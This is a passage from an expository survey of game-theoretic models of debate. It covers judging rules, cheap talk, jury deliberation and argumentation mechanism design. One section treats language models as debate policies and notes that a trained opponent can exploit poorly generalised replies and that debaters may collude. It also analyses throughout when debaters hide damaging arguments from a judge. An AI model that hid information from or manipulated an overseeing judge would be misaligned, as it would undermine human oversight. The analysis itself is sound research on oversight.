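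A judge can sometimes benefit when debaters randomise. Heckett and Conitzer give an example where the possible moves are rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move that ties with each of the others. The judge applies the usual rules and tosses a coin for ties. Each debater knows which moves the other has. In 90% of debates, each side has one move, and the deserving side's move beats its opponent's. In the other 10%, the deserving side has rock, paper and scissors, while its opponent has all four moves.

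The deserving side always wins in the ordinary cases. In the unusual case, it randomises over its three moves and wins half the time, so the judge's overall error is 5%. Heckett and Conitzer prove that any rule under which both sides can settle on definite moves has an error of at least 10%. Under such a rule, a definite move that wins for the deserving side in the unusual case would also win for an undeserving debater who has that move in one of the ordinary cases. Each of the three ordinary cases is three times as likely as the unusual one, so this would add more error than it removed.

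### Turning a long debate into a single choice

An analyst can rewrite a debate of any length as one simultaneous choice. Each debater writes out a full strategy in advance, and a clerk plays the two strategies against each other and reports the result. The table of results for every pair of strategies is the game's *normal form*. Heckett and Conitzer use this conversion to argue that their single-action framework also covers debates with several rounds, though they acknowledge that it can make the description of a game far larger. In the example with two types and three moves, the table has 9 × 729 = 6,561 cells even when each debater takes only one turn.

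The conversion also hides the fact that different strategies can produce the same debate. Heckett and Conitzer illustrate this with a game in which the first debater goes left or right and the second, having seen this, does the same. The first has two strategies and the second has four. The table shows what the judge sees for each pair, with L for left and R for right:

| First debater | Second always goes left | Second always goes right | Second copies the first | Second does the opposite |
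|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | L, L | L, R | L, L | L, R |
| Right | R, L | R, R | R, R | R, L |

The table has eight cells but only four different transcripts. If the first debater goes left, the judge cannot tell an opponent who always goes left from one who copies, because the two act differently only when the first debater goes right, so the judge cannot make one win and the other lose. Similarly, if Ann shows her document, no judge can reward Ben for what he would have done if she had passed.

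Heckett and Conitzer's main results assume that the judge can choose the verdict in every cell freely. In a debate with several rounds, the judge must give the same verdict in all cells with the same transcript, so a rule with a low error in the simultaneous game may have no counterpart in the multi-round game. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their bounds on the judge's error can be proved under this restriction.

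### A language model as a strategy

A trained language model fits the definition of a behaviour strategy closely. Its input in a debate consists of its role, such as which answer it must defend, any private context, such as documents the judge cannot see, and the transcript so far. From these it computes a probability for each possible next word, and so for each possible reply:

π(reply | role, private context, transcript).

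The role and private context correspond to the type, and the transcript to the history. The function π, which researchers call the model's policy, is defined for every input that fits in the model's context window, including evidence the model will never receive and turns it will never reach. When developers use the same model on both sides of a debate, one policy supplies both debaters' strategies. The strategy is pure if the program always selects the most probable next word instead of sampling.

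If the model receives its private documents and the whole transcript at every turn, it has perfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem applies. The model can lose perfect recall in a long debate if the program drops the opening turns to save space. It may then be unable to keep its later answers consistent with a position it chose at random at the start.

A theorist's strategy and a model's policy differ most at turns that the debaters rarely reach. In theory, Brian's reply to every possible opening is the best one available to him, and Alice relies on this when she chooses her opening. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using its training debates. If an opening seldom comes up in those debates, the model's reply to it depends mainly on how the model generalises from other cases, and may be poor. An opponent trained against that model can learn to exploit the poor reply, so play may not settle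 where backward induction predicts.

Researchers can at least test these replies directly by giving the model an altered transcript and recording what it does. They can repeat this as often as they like, which is hardly possible with a human debater. A judge who ran such tests could base the verdict on several branches of the debate. This would partly avoid the problem that Heckett and Conitzer describe, although each extra branch takes more computation.

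The definition of a strategy also allows it to prescribe the best move no matter how hard that move is to find. But a model has limited computing power, so some research on AI debate considers only strategies that an efficient algorithm could carry out.

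## Utilities: what each debater wants, and how type changes it

How good a debater's strategy is depends on what the debater wants, which may vary with its type. But a type can also change only what the debater is able to do. Ann wants the judge to accept the claim whether or not she has her document, but she can show it only if she has it. Some types combine the two. In *Deliberative Voting*, a model of juries, a juror's type includes both information and personal preferences, such as what the juror takes "reasonable doubt" to mean.

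### Unwilling and unable

A judge often can't tell these two kinds of difference apart. Ann stays silent if she has no document, but she may also stay silent if she has one and dreads having it rebutted. The difference emerges when circumstances change. If Ben becomes less likely to have a rebuttal, Ann may now present the document she was holding back, but she still can't present one if she has none.

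A modeller can nevertheless represent a limit on what a debater can do in its payoffs, using Harsanyi's device of giving an unavailable move a payoff so low that the debater has no reason to try it. In Heckett and Conitzer's version, if only one debater attempts an argument it lacks, that debater gets 0 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets ½. Attempting a missing argument is therefore never better than doing nothing, which is always possible. Against a genuine argument, the attempt earns 0 and doing nothing earns at least 0. Against a missing argument, the attempt earns ½ and doing nothing earns 1. In their story of the two economists, the politician checks every historical example, and an economist whose example does not support their side loses at once.

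The rewriting works because the check never fails and because these debaters can do no worse than lose. Suppose the judge catches only 80% of forgeries, and Ann loses the debate if caught but faces no further penalty. If she doesn't have her document, she gets 0 by passing. If she forges it, she wins when the judge misses the forgery and Ben has no rebuttal, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so she forges. To stop her, the judge would have to add a fine worth more than 0.175, since she would pay it 80% of the time.

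The reverse translation usually fails because what a debater is willing to do can depend on the odds, and a fixed list of available arguments can't reproduce that.

### What win-or-lose utility assumes

Ann and Ben have so far cared only about winning, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. With only two outcomes, these numbers fit any debater who would rather win than lose. The substantive assumption is that nothing else about the debate matters to either of them. In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the state of the world enters the judge's utility, because the judge wants the deserving side to win, but it affects the debaters only by limiting what they can say. A debater is as pleased to win with the wrong answer as with the right one, and doesn't care whether it won narrowly or what anyone thinks of it afterwards.

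If the judge can return a verdict between victory and defeat, it is a much stronger assumption that the debaters' utilities always sum to 1. Suppose the judge can impose a settlement that Ann values at 0.7 and Ben at 0.6. Their utilities then sum to 1.3, and both prefer the settlement to an even chance of winning or losing. Rahwan and Larson's agents, who want their own arguments accepted, can also all get high utility from the same outcome. A model can keep the game zero-sum by dividing one point between the debaters according to the judge's final belief, but this assumes that both are risk-neutral.

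Zero-sum utility also rules out collusion, because any deal that helped one debater would hurt the other. Small additions to the payoffs make collusion possible again. Suppose preparing for the debate lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and their chances of winning are the same whether both prepare or neither does. Both then gain 0.1 by agreeing not to prepare, and the judge hears a worse debate. The agreement may be hard to enforce if they meet only once, since each side would like to prepare in secret. Two lobbyists who appear before the same committee every year have more ways to enforce it.

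How realistic this is depends on who is debating. Heckett and Conitzer contrast vendors, who naturally argue for their own products, with people asked to take a side in which they had no previous interest. People in the second group come closer to caring only about the verdict, whereas vendors also care about their reputation and future sales.

### When being rebutted is costly

Suppose that Ann bears a private cost c if she shows her document and Ben rebuts it. The cost might be embarrassment, or the loss of future clients. Winning is still worth 1 to her and an ordinary loss 0. If she thinks Ben holds a rebuttal with probability p, and expects him to use it, showing the document is worth

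(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−c) = (1 − p) − pc.

Hiding it is worth 0. She therefore shows it when (1 − p) − pc ≥ 0, which is the same as

p ≤ 1/(1 + c).

At the original p = 0.3, an Ann with c = 1 expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from showing the document, so she shows it. An Ann with c = 3 expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so she hides it. The two have the same document and the same opinion of Ben, and differ only in how much they mind being rebutted. If these two types are equally common, the judge sees the document in 30 debates out of 100 instead of 60, and Ann wins 21 instead of 42. She loses the other 21 because she hid a document that Ben could not have answered.

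Showing the document was a dominant strategy when Ann cared only about winning. With any positive cost c it no longer is, because she would do better to hide the document if she knew that Ben had a rebuttal. Her choice now depends on how likely she thinks he is to have one. In the archive version, Ben is more likely to have found something if Ann has, so finding the document raises her probability p from 0.3 to 0.4. If c = 2, her threshold is 1/3, so she shows the document in the original debate and hides it in the archive version.

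The game is also no longer zero-sum. When Ben rebuts Ann, their payoffs add up to 1 − c, and if she had kept quiet, he would still have won and she would have saved c. Ann should ignore any announcement Ben makes beforehand that he has a rebuttal. She can't check it, Ben loses nothing by making it, and he would make it even without a rebuttal, since he wins if she believes him.

### Claims that nobody can check

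Ben's announcement is what economists call cheap talk, in which messages affect payoffs only by changing what the listener does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two traditions. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, as with Ann's document, so a judge may learn something from a speaker's silence. In the other, which includes cheap talk, speakers can say anything.

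Models of cheap talk usually make the judge a player, who hears the speaker and then does whatever seems best, with no rule announced in advance. The judge's best action depends on what the judge believes after hearing the message, so the analysis needs a new criterion, **perfect Bayesian equilibrium**, which is a set of strategies together with a set of beliefs. Each player's strategy must be best at every point where that player acts, given that player's beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. It doesn't apply after a message that no type was supposed to send, because such a message had probability zero. The judge may then believe almost anything, and this freedom is important when there are two speakers.

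*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model. A speaker knows the state of the world, and a judge who does not know it chooses an action that affects both. Suppose the judge must set an award of damages, y, measured in millions. The correct award, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge wants y to match θ and loses (y − θ)². The speaker wants an award that is higher than θ by a known bias b, and loses (y − θ − b)². Let b = 0.1.

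An exact report can't survive. If the judge took the speaker's figure literally, a speaker who knew that the right award was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the judge subtracted 0.1 to allow for this, the speaker would add 0.2. But the speaker may still be able to report honestly whether the figure is "low" or "high". Let a be the point that separates them. After "low" the judge awards the average of the low figures, a/2, and after "high" the average of the high ones, (1 + a)/2. For the speaker to report honestly on both sides of the cut, it must be indifferent between the two awards when θ is exactly a. Its ideal award is then a + b, which must lie halfway between them:

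a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], so a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut is at 0.3, and the judge awards 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A speaker below the cut would like a little more than 0.15 but still prefers it to 0.65, which is too much even with its bias.

A third message is impossible at this bias. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4b, or 0.4 here, longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive x. Three messages would require a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages are impossible, so the judge learns nothing.

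Talk at b = 0.1 still helps both sides considerably. The judge's expected loss falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.031, and the speaker's falls from 0.093 to 0.041. This fits Crawford and Sobel's more general finding that, before the speaker learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. The speaker's temptation to exaggerate still hurts the speaker itself, since its expected loss would be only b², or 0.01, if it could commit in advance to report exactly. The judge can't rely on even the two-message result, because there is always a babbling equilibrium too.

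Crawford and Sobel proved, under further assumptions, that the judge does better in the most informative equilibrium when the debater's preferences are closer to the judge's. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, and gave a corrected proof of the theorem.

People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as the model predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that speakers transmit less information when their preferences diverge from the listener's, and that average payoffs are very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But speakers consistently revealed more about the true state than the model predicts. This is some evidence against the assumption that speakers don't care about truth, but it is not conclusive, because people who work out only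 the first step or two of the exaggerating and discounting could also reveal too much.

### A speaker whose motive is hidden

The judge in the damages case knows the speaker's bias exactly, but more often a judge doesn't know whether the speaker is biased at all. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the speaker knows which it is. The speaker is truthful with probability h. Otherwise the speaker wants the judge to believe yes, and says yes whatever the truth is.

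If the answer is yes, the judge is certain to hear "yes". If it is no, the judge hears "yes" only from a biased speaker, with probability 1 − h. After hearing "yes", the judge should therefore believe it with probability

½ / [½ + ½(1 − h)] = 1/(2 − h).

At h = 0.6 this is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. In 100 such cases the judge hears "yes" 70 times, and 20 of those are lies. In the other 30 the judge hears "no" and can be certain it is true, because only a truthful speaker says "no".

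This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as long as the truthful type wants the judge's belief to be accurate. A speaker known to be biased could not move the judge from 0.5. Because the judge is unsure of the speaker's type, a biased speaker can raise the judge's belief to 0.71, but an honest speaker can raise it no further. A judge who acts only on a probability of at least 0.75 would not act on an honest speaker's true yes unless h were at least two-thirds.

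The honest type can be an ordinary speaker with a high cost of lying. Suppose that every speaker gains 1 if the judge says yes, but that speakers differ in how much they dislike lying. If the judge acts on a speaker's "yes", those whose cost of lying is above 1 will tell the truth and the rest will not, so h is the share of speakers whose cost is above 1. The cost of lying therefore makes a speaker's claim informative to the judge. Ann's cost of being rebutted is the same kind of utility, but it has the opposite effect because it makes her hide a true document.

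### What a second speaker adds

Debate presumably helps because a second speaker can contradict a liar. In the yes-or-no example, that depends on who the second speaker is. With one speaker and h = 0.6, a judge who always accepts the speaker's answer is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. Suppose we add a second speaker who is also truthful with probability 0.6, independently of the first. If this speaker's lies would also favour yes, a "no" from either speaker shows that the answer is no. The judge then errs only when the answer is no and both speakers lie, which happens in 8 cases out of 100.

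If the second speaker would lie only in favour of "no", the two speakers agree in 60 cases out of 100, and the judge can then be certain. In the other 40 they disagree, and the judge is back at even odds. Guessing in those cases produces 20 errors, the same number as with one speaker. An opposing speaker therefore helps a judge who wants to be certain as often as possible, but a judge who only wants fewer errors would do better with a second speaker who has the same temptation as the first.

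Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) reaches the opposite ranking. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, where a speaker has a known bias and no preference for honesty, it has the judge consult two experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never beneficial, because the second has little reason to correct an exaggeration that it also likes. If their biases are opposed, consulting both is always beneficial. A single round of reports never reveals the exact state to the judge, but an extended debate in which an expert can offer a rebuttal may reveal it fully. The usual intuition in favour of opposing advocates is therefore sound when the judge knows what both of them want, but much less safe when the judge hopes that one of them is honest.

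The order of speaking also matters. In the damages case, two speakers might each want an award 0.1 above the true value θ and have to report at the same time. If the judge accepts the lower figure, both may as well tell the truth. While one is truthful, the other gains nothing by exaggerating and only reduces the award by reporting less than θ. The judge then learns θ exactly, even though both speakers would like to mislead.

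This equilibrium relies on the judge being free to believe anything after a surprise. The speakers are never supposed to disagree, so if they do, the judge may believe the lower figure. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 2002) studies when several speakers can reveal everything, and an earlier draft (Battaglini 1999) proposes a test for equilibria like this one. The test supposes that each speaker has a tiny chance of having observed the wrong state without knowing it. Disagreements then sometimes happen by accident, and Bayes' rule determines what the judge should believe. In the damages case, two equally reliable speakers are equally likely to be mistaken, so the judge should award the average of their figures. A speaker who knows this can add 0.2 to the truth and get exactly the award it wants. The draft argues that in problems with a single dimension, such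 as the size of an award, no equilibrium that reveals everything survives the test.

A judge who could commit to a rule in advance would have an easier time because, as Battaglini points out, they could threaten to choose something bad for everyone whenever the reports disagree. Without commitment the threat isn't credible, because a judge faced with two conflicting reports would rather choose the best option given what they said. This is one reason results about announced judging rules don't carry over to judges who just listen and decide.

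Battaglini's main result is that when a decision has more than one dimension, two speakers can generally reveal everything, however far their interests are from the judge's. Suppose a legislature must set both a pollution limit and a subsidy. One lobbyist wants a laxer limit but agrees with the legislature about the subsidy, and a second wants a bigger subsidy but agrees about the limit. The legislature can ask the first only about the subsidy and the second only about the limit. The first lobbyist can't affect the limit, which depends on the second's report, so its only remaining interest is in getting the subsidy right. For the same reason, the second's only remaining interest is in getting the limit right.

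Real biases seldom match two separate questions this neatly, but the judge can choose the questions. The judge asks each speaker about a combination of the two issues on which small changes around the judge's ideal point leave that speaker no better or worse off. With quadratic losses like those above and simultaneous reports, this works as long as the two speakers' ideal points don't lie on one line through the judge's. If they do, both speakers are trustworthy about the same combination, and the judge has no trustworthy source for the rest. According to the 1999 draft, the equilibrium still holds with small observation errors, and it exists even if neither speaker knows the other's ideal point.

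Battaglini uses this to explain a puzzle about the United States Congress. He cites a study by Krehbiel (1991) in which a third of committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, had a statistically significant ideological bias. If closer preferences make for better information, the House should instead want committees whose members think like the House as a whole. With several dimensions, however, a committee of extremists can still be a useful source as long as someone else is extreme in a different direction. Battaglini's opening example fits this general idea better than it fits the theorem. When the House discussed the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmentalists spoke almost entirely about health and their opponents about jobs. In the theorem, speakers report on whatever they have no reason to distort, which need not be the subject they care about most.

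The result also assumes that the state could lie anywhere in the space. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) reexamined the question for more general sets of states. If some states are impossible, the two reports may combine to describe one of them. The judge must still respond, and a speaker might prefer that response to the result of telling the truth.

### Debaters who also vote

Many debates have no separate judge. Members of a legislature or jury argue and then vote, so each is both a debater and part of the audience. In 1990, David Austen-Smith modeled legislators who engage in a round of cheap talk before making proposals and choosing between them by majority rule. A speech here can matter only by changing what other members believe about a bill's effects, and he found that even a fairly weak test of credibility left few opportunities for that.

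*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) studies groups whose members don't know one another's preferences. The 2005 draft works through a jury of three. The defendant is guilty or innocent with equal odds, and each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability r. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a severe juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror is cautious with probability q, and only they know their type. The jurors first hold a straw poll, in which each reports what their evidence suggests, and then vote.

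Suppose the others report truthfully, and consider a severe juror whose own evidence points to innocence. Under majority rule, a false report of "guilty" changes the verdict in only two situations. If both other jurors are cautious and both have evidence of guilt, the lie makes the evidence look unanimous and produces a conviction, which the severe juror wants. If both others are severe and both have evidence of innocence, the lie convinces them to convict when nobody, including the liar, would want to. The juror's gain in the first case equals the loss in the second, so honesty is best when the second is at least as likely:

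(1 − q)² [r³ + (1 − r)³] ≥ q² r(1 − r).

With evidence that is right 80% of the time, this holds if q is at most about 0.64. By symmetry, a cautious juror with evidence of guilt will be honest if q is at least about 0.36. Everyone tells the truth when q is between those figures. The range widens as the evidence improves, because jurors with good evidence mostly see the same thing, so a lie is more likely to mislead people who share the liar's aims.

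If a conviction requires all three votes, a severe juror can lie without risk. After falsely reporting "guilty", the juror can still prevent a conviction by voting to acquit if both other reports are "innocent". The lie therefore affects the verdict only when it helps the juror, so truthful reporting in the straw poll is not an equilibrium for any value of q. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that unanimity rule allows full sharing of information only if it is common knowledge that the members always have identical preferences.

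Jurors can be more honest when they don't know each other's preferences. The draft cites a result by Coughlan (2000) that if jurors' preferences differ and everyone knows them, full sharing fails under every voting rule. A severe juror who knew that the other two were cautious would lie. Jurors who don't know which side the others are on stay honest because they fear misleading their own side. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a discussion can hinder full sharing. In the yes-or-no example, such a declaration would have helped the judge, who could then have ignored the biased speakers and believed the honest ones. The judge there was not one of the speakers, and a liar risked nothing by being believed.

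This kind of honesty depends on what members think of the rest of the group. According to *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007), which does not require members to have common beliefs, truthful equilibria exist if and only if people of every possible preference type are optimistic that most of the group is like them. This condition is easier to satisfy in a small group. If each member is cautious with probability 0.55, a jury of three has a cautious majority about 57% of the time, but a body of 1,001 has one more than 99.9% of the time, so its severe members can be almost sure they are outnumbered. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora studies elections in which voters sometimes agree on who the right candidate is and sometimes divide by ideology. In these elections, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule if the electorate is large enough.

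## When revealing every argument is the best strategy

In the cheap-talk models, experts and jurors report a number or a one-word finding that nobody can check. Argumentation theorists instead study debaters who put forward arguments that can defeat one another, and a judge who applies a fixed test to decide which arguments stand. Rahwan and Larson asked when the judge can count on debaters to reveal all their arguments, including any that would hurt their own side.

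### Which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a debate to a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Dung wanted this model to capture the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. The model ignores the content of the arguments, so two debates with the same pattern of attacks have the same result. Some later authors, including Rahwan and Larson, call an attack a defeat.

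In his first example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking peace negotiations. The first blames the second's government because it does not recognise his (argument i1). The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either (a). These two arguments attack each other. The first then says that her government is a terrorist government (i2), which would justify refusing to recognise it. So i2 attacks a, and nothing attacks i2.

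A set of arguments S *defends* an argument if S attacks everything that attacks it. Let F(S) be the set of all the arguments that S defends. The judge starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly:

- F(∅) = {i2}, because nothing attacks i2 and it needs no defence.
- F({i2}) = {i1, i2}, because i2 attacks a, which is the only attacker of i1.
- F({i1, i2}) = {i1, i2}, so the process stops.

The result is the grounded extension, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. Here the judge accepts both of the first speaker's arguments and rejects the reply. If the first speaker had not made the accusation of terrorism, F(∅) would have been empty, and the judge would have accepted nothing from either side. Every finite debate has exactly one grounded extension, which makes the grounded extension convenient as a judging rule.

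### An argument worth hiding

Rahwan and Larson call their approach argumentation mechanism design. Each debater's type is again the set of arguments it can make. A debater can hide some of these arguments, but the outside verifier prevents it from inventing others. All the debaters reveal their arguments at the same time. The judge pools the revealed arguments and accepts the grounded extension, and a debater's utility is the number of its own arguments that the judge accepts.

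Their main example has three debaters. Debater x holds α1, α4 and α5, y holds α2, and z holds α3. The defeats run in a chain: α1 defeats α2, α2 defeats α3, and α3 defeats both α4 and α5. The example is abstract, but it could describe a town that is considering a bridge:

- α4: the bridge would shorten journeys (x, a developer).
- α5: the bridge would bring in trade (x).
- α3: a survey found the ground too soft for a bridge (z, an engineer).
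- α2: the surveyors used a faulty instrument (y, a local resident).
- α1: a test certificate shows that the instrument worked properly (x).

If everyone reveals everything, the certificate defeats the complaint about the instrument, so the survey survives and defeats both of the developer's arguments for the bridge. The judge accepts α1 and α3, which gives the developer (x) one accepted argument, y none and z one. (The paper swaps the labels y and z when it lists these utilities.) If the developer hides the certificate, the complaint defeats the survey. The judge then accepts α2, α4 and α5, which gives the developer two accepted arguments instead of one.

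Hiding the certificate is not always better for x, whose utility depends on what the others reveal:

| What y and z reveal | x reveals everything | x hides α1 |
|---|---|---|
| α2 and α3 | 1 | 2 |
| only α3 | 1 | 0 |
| only α2 | 3 | 2 |
| nothing | 3 | 2 |

So x has no dominant strategy, but y and z do, because neither can lose by revealing its only argument. The developer can therefore expect to be in the first row and will hide the certificate. Hiding it works only if nobody else has a copy. If a fourth debater held the certificate and nothing else, that debater would reveal it, and the judge would accept α1 and α3 whatever the developer did.

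### A sufficient condition for honesty

The certificate harms the developer's case indirectly. Argument α *indirectly defeats* β if a chain of defeats leads from α to β in an odd number of steps, so an ordinary defeat, which has one step, also counts. The certificate indirectly defeats α4 in three steps, because it defeats the complaint, which defeats the survey, which defeats α4. A chain with an even number of steps is an indirect defence.

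Rahwan and Larson prove that the judging rule is strategy-proof if no debater holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of their own. The proof depends on showing that an accepted argument β stays accepted when someone adds a new argument that does not indirectly defeat it. The new argument cannot defeat β itself, since that would be a chain of one step. It also cannot defeat an argument that β relies on for its defence, because that defender is two steps from β and defeating it would complete a chain of three. The same reasoning applies to the defender's own defenders, and so on back to the arguments that nothing attacked. β therefore keeps all its support, and the judge still accepts it.

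Suppose one debater reveals its arguments one at a time while what the others reveal stays fixed. Under the condition, a new argument never makes the judge reject any of that debater's arguments that were already accepted, and the judge may accept the new one too. The debater's total therefore never falls, and it is highest when the debater has revealed everything. This holds whatever the others reveal, so revealing everything is a dominant strategy. The condition has to cover chains through every argument that anyone might make, including those not yet revealed, because an opponent could reveal an argument that completes a chain.

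The condition is harder to satisfy than Rahwan and Larson's interpretation suggests. They interpret it as consistency, meaning that no opponent can expose a contradiction among a debater's arguments. But the developer fails the condition without contradicting itself, because it wants a bridge and has a document that helps the other side. The lawyer with a damaging letter is in the same position. The theorem therefore guarantees full disclosure only from debaters who hold nothing that could damage their own arguments, and a judge usually worries most about debaters who do hold something damaging.

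The theorem also depends heavily on the utility function. Alice and Brian, who were choosing between the ballet and the soccer match, satisfy the condition because each person's objection defends their own proposal. If they cared only about how many of their arguments were accepted, they would both raise their objections and stay at home. But they care about the outing, so each may do better by holding the objection back.

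Rahwan and Larson justify counting accepted arguments by noting that debaters, for instance in political campaigns, lose face when an audience rejects what they say. But their formula leaves out this loss. Rejected and hidden arguments both add nothing to a debater's utility, so a debater loses nothing by trying a weak argument. If rejection lowered utility even slightly, a debater with a single argument would hide it whenever they expected a rebuttal, as Ann did when she minded being rebutted. They would do so even though they satisfy the condition, since they have no second argument to conflict with the first.

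### Is the condition necessary?

Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, that if the rule is strategy-proof then no debater holds arguments that directly or indirectly defeat one another, and they combine the two results into an "if and only if". To prove the converse, they take one graph that violates the condition, the one in the bridge example, and show that a debater gains by hiding an argument. This proves that hiding an argument can be better than revealing them all when the condition is violated, but not that it always is.

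Revealing every argument can be optimal even when one of a debater's arguments directly defeats another. Suppose the only possible arguments are a and b, and a defeats b. If a debater who holds both reveals both, one argument, a, is accepted. Revealing only a or only b also gives one accepted argument, and revealing nothing gives none, so no other choice does better than revealing both.

The bridge example provides a less artificial counterexample. Suppose the developer has the certificate and only one argument for the bridge, α4. If y and z both reveal their arguments, the developer has one accepted argument whether it reveals the certificate or hides it. In the other three cases, revealing the certificate gives it one more accepted argument. Full revelation is now a dominant strategy, even though α1 still indirectly defeats α4. Whether the developer hides the certificate thus depends on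 whether the modeller counts shorter journeys and more trade as two arguments or one, which seems odd.

The condition is still sufficient, and nobody can simply drop it, because a debater can do better by hiding arguments in some of the frameworks that violate it. An exact condition for these preferences would have to compare the number of arguments a debater saves by hiding something with the number given up.

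### Debaters who care about one argument

In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, published the following year, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé described the earlier preferences as "rarely seen in practice". They assumed instead that each debater has one *focal argument* that it wants the judge to accept, and values its other arguments only as means to that end. This assumption suits the developer, who presumably cares only about getting a bridge. If α4 is its focal argument and the certificate is its only other argument, the developer loses by revealing both and wins by hiding the certificate. The arguments and defeats are the same as in the last example, where honesty was a dominant strategy, but the change in utility makes hiding the certificate the better choice.

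Under these preferences, the rule is strategy-proof if none of a debater's arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument. This condition is easier to satisfy than the earlier one because conflicts among the debater's other arguments no longer matter. A debater also doesn't need to know everything its opponents might say, only that no chain of defeats could lead from its own arguments to its focal one.

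Rahwan and colleagues also show that the rule is strategy-proof if and only if hiding arguments can never rescue a focal argument that would lose under full revelation, whatever the other debaters reveal. This condition nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to apply.

They also show that their simpler condition on chains is not necessary. In the bridge example, suppose the developer also has a design for deep foundations that would make the soft ground harmless. The design defeats the survey directly, so α4 survives with or without the certificate, and the developer gains nothing by hiding the certificate. The judge accepts all three of the developer's arguments whatever y and z reveal, so the same graph is another counterexample to the 2008 converse.

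So far the verifier has prevented debaters from inventing arguments. Without one, a debater might claim any argument that would help. For example, a developer who knows nothing about the instrument might say it was faulty. Rahwan and colleagues show that the rule remains strategy-proof under a second condition, that each debater already holds every argument that would indirectly defend its focal argument.

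This is a severe restriction. If a debater might or might not hold some helpful argument, the condition fails for the type that lacks it. So the theorem doesn't cover debates where the judge is unsure whether a debater has the arguments to defend its position, even though that uncertainty is a common reason to hold a debate.

### When the judge has to break a tie

When two arguments attack each other and no other argument settles the conflict, the grounded extension includes neither. Dung's example has two arguments about Richard Nixon, that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. A judge willing to take a side could instead use a *preferred extension*, which is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together defend every member, where no larger such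 set contains it. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the judge has to choose between them.

In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan studied how this choice affects honesty. They first show that no deterministic rule can always pick a preferred extension while ignoring the names of the debaters and the arguments. If two debaters each hold one of the Nixon arguments, their positions are identical apart from the names, so a rule that ignores names has no basis for preferring either.

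They therefore let the judge draw a preferred extension at random, which creates a new reason to hide arguments. In one of their examples, a debater wants the judge to accept argument F and also holds argument B, which does not defeat F even indirectly. There are three preferred extensions if the debater reveals both arguments and two if it hides B, and F belongs to one extension in either case. Each extension is equally likely to be drawn, so hiding B raises the debater's chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2.

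Pan and colleagues find a condition that makes the random rule strategy-proof when debaters can only hide arguments. The condition is that no chain of defeats, followed in either direction, connects a debater's focal argument to any other argument the debater holds. Those other arguments then have no effect on the debater's chance of success, so the debater has no reason to hide or reveal them.

The earlier results hold again if the graph has no cycles, because the preferred and grounded extensions are then the same. They also hold under two more cautious rules. Under the first, the judge accepts only the arguments in every preferred extension. Under the second, the judge accepts the *ideal extension*, the largest set of arguments that lies within every preferred extension and can defend itself. Both rules give a single answer, and Pan and colleagues suspect that this is why the results hold.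 In the Nixon example, however, the judge accepts no arguments under either rule. A judge who insists on a winner in every such standoff loses the guarantee of honesty.

### Paying debaters to disclose

All these results restrict which arguments a debater may hold. Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni instead choose the debaters' utilities so that disclosure is worthwhile. They use *structured* argumentation, in which a debater builds arguments from rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts an assumption the other relies on.

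A model that represents the parts of arguments can show two people building an argument that neither could make alone. Fan and Toni, in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*, take an example from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which jurors decide whether a boy is guilty of murder. Two witnesses have testified against him. Juror 8 knows that the second witness contradicted the first, and that poor eyesight would make the second unreliable. Juror 9 knows that the second witness has poor eyesight. By combining what they know, they can reject both witnesses. If the model listed only each juror's complete arguments, the case against the second witness would be on neither list, and the judge would miss it even if both jurors revealed their full lists.

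In this model, a juror engaged in joint inquiry loses a point for each relevant item withheld and another for each item invented. Full and truthful disclosure is therefore a dominant strategy, as expected when the utility function directly measures disclosure. The model may describe colleagues who want to find the answer together, but it offers no way to get the same behaviour from an advocate who wants to win.

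Fan and Toni (2016), in *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, consider a married couple planning a dinner party, each with their own interests. The husband chooses meat or fish, and the wife chooses red or white wine. Meat with red is worth 2 to him and 1 to her, fish with white is worth 1 to him and 2 to her, and the other combinations are worth nothing to either. Each knows only their own payoffs. They debate claims such as "fish with white wine is the best combination for both of us", and either can defeat such a claim by revealing that they prefer something else.

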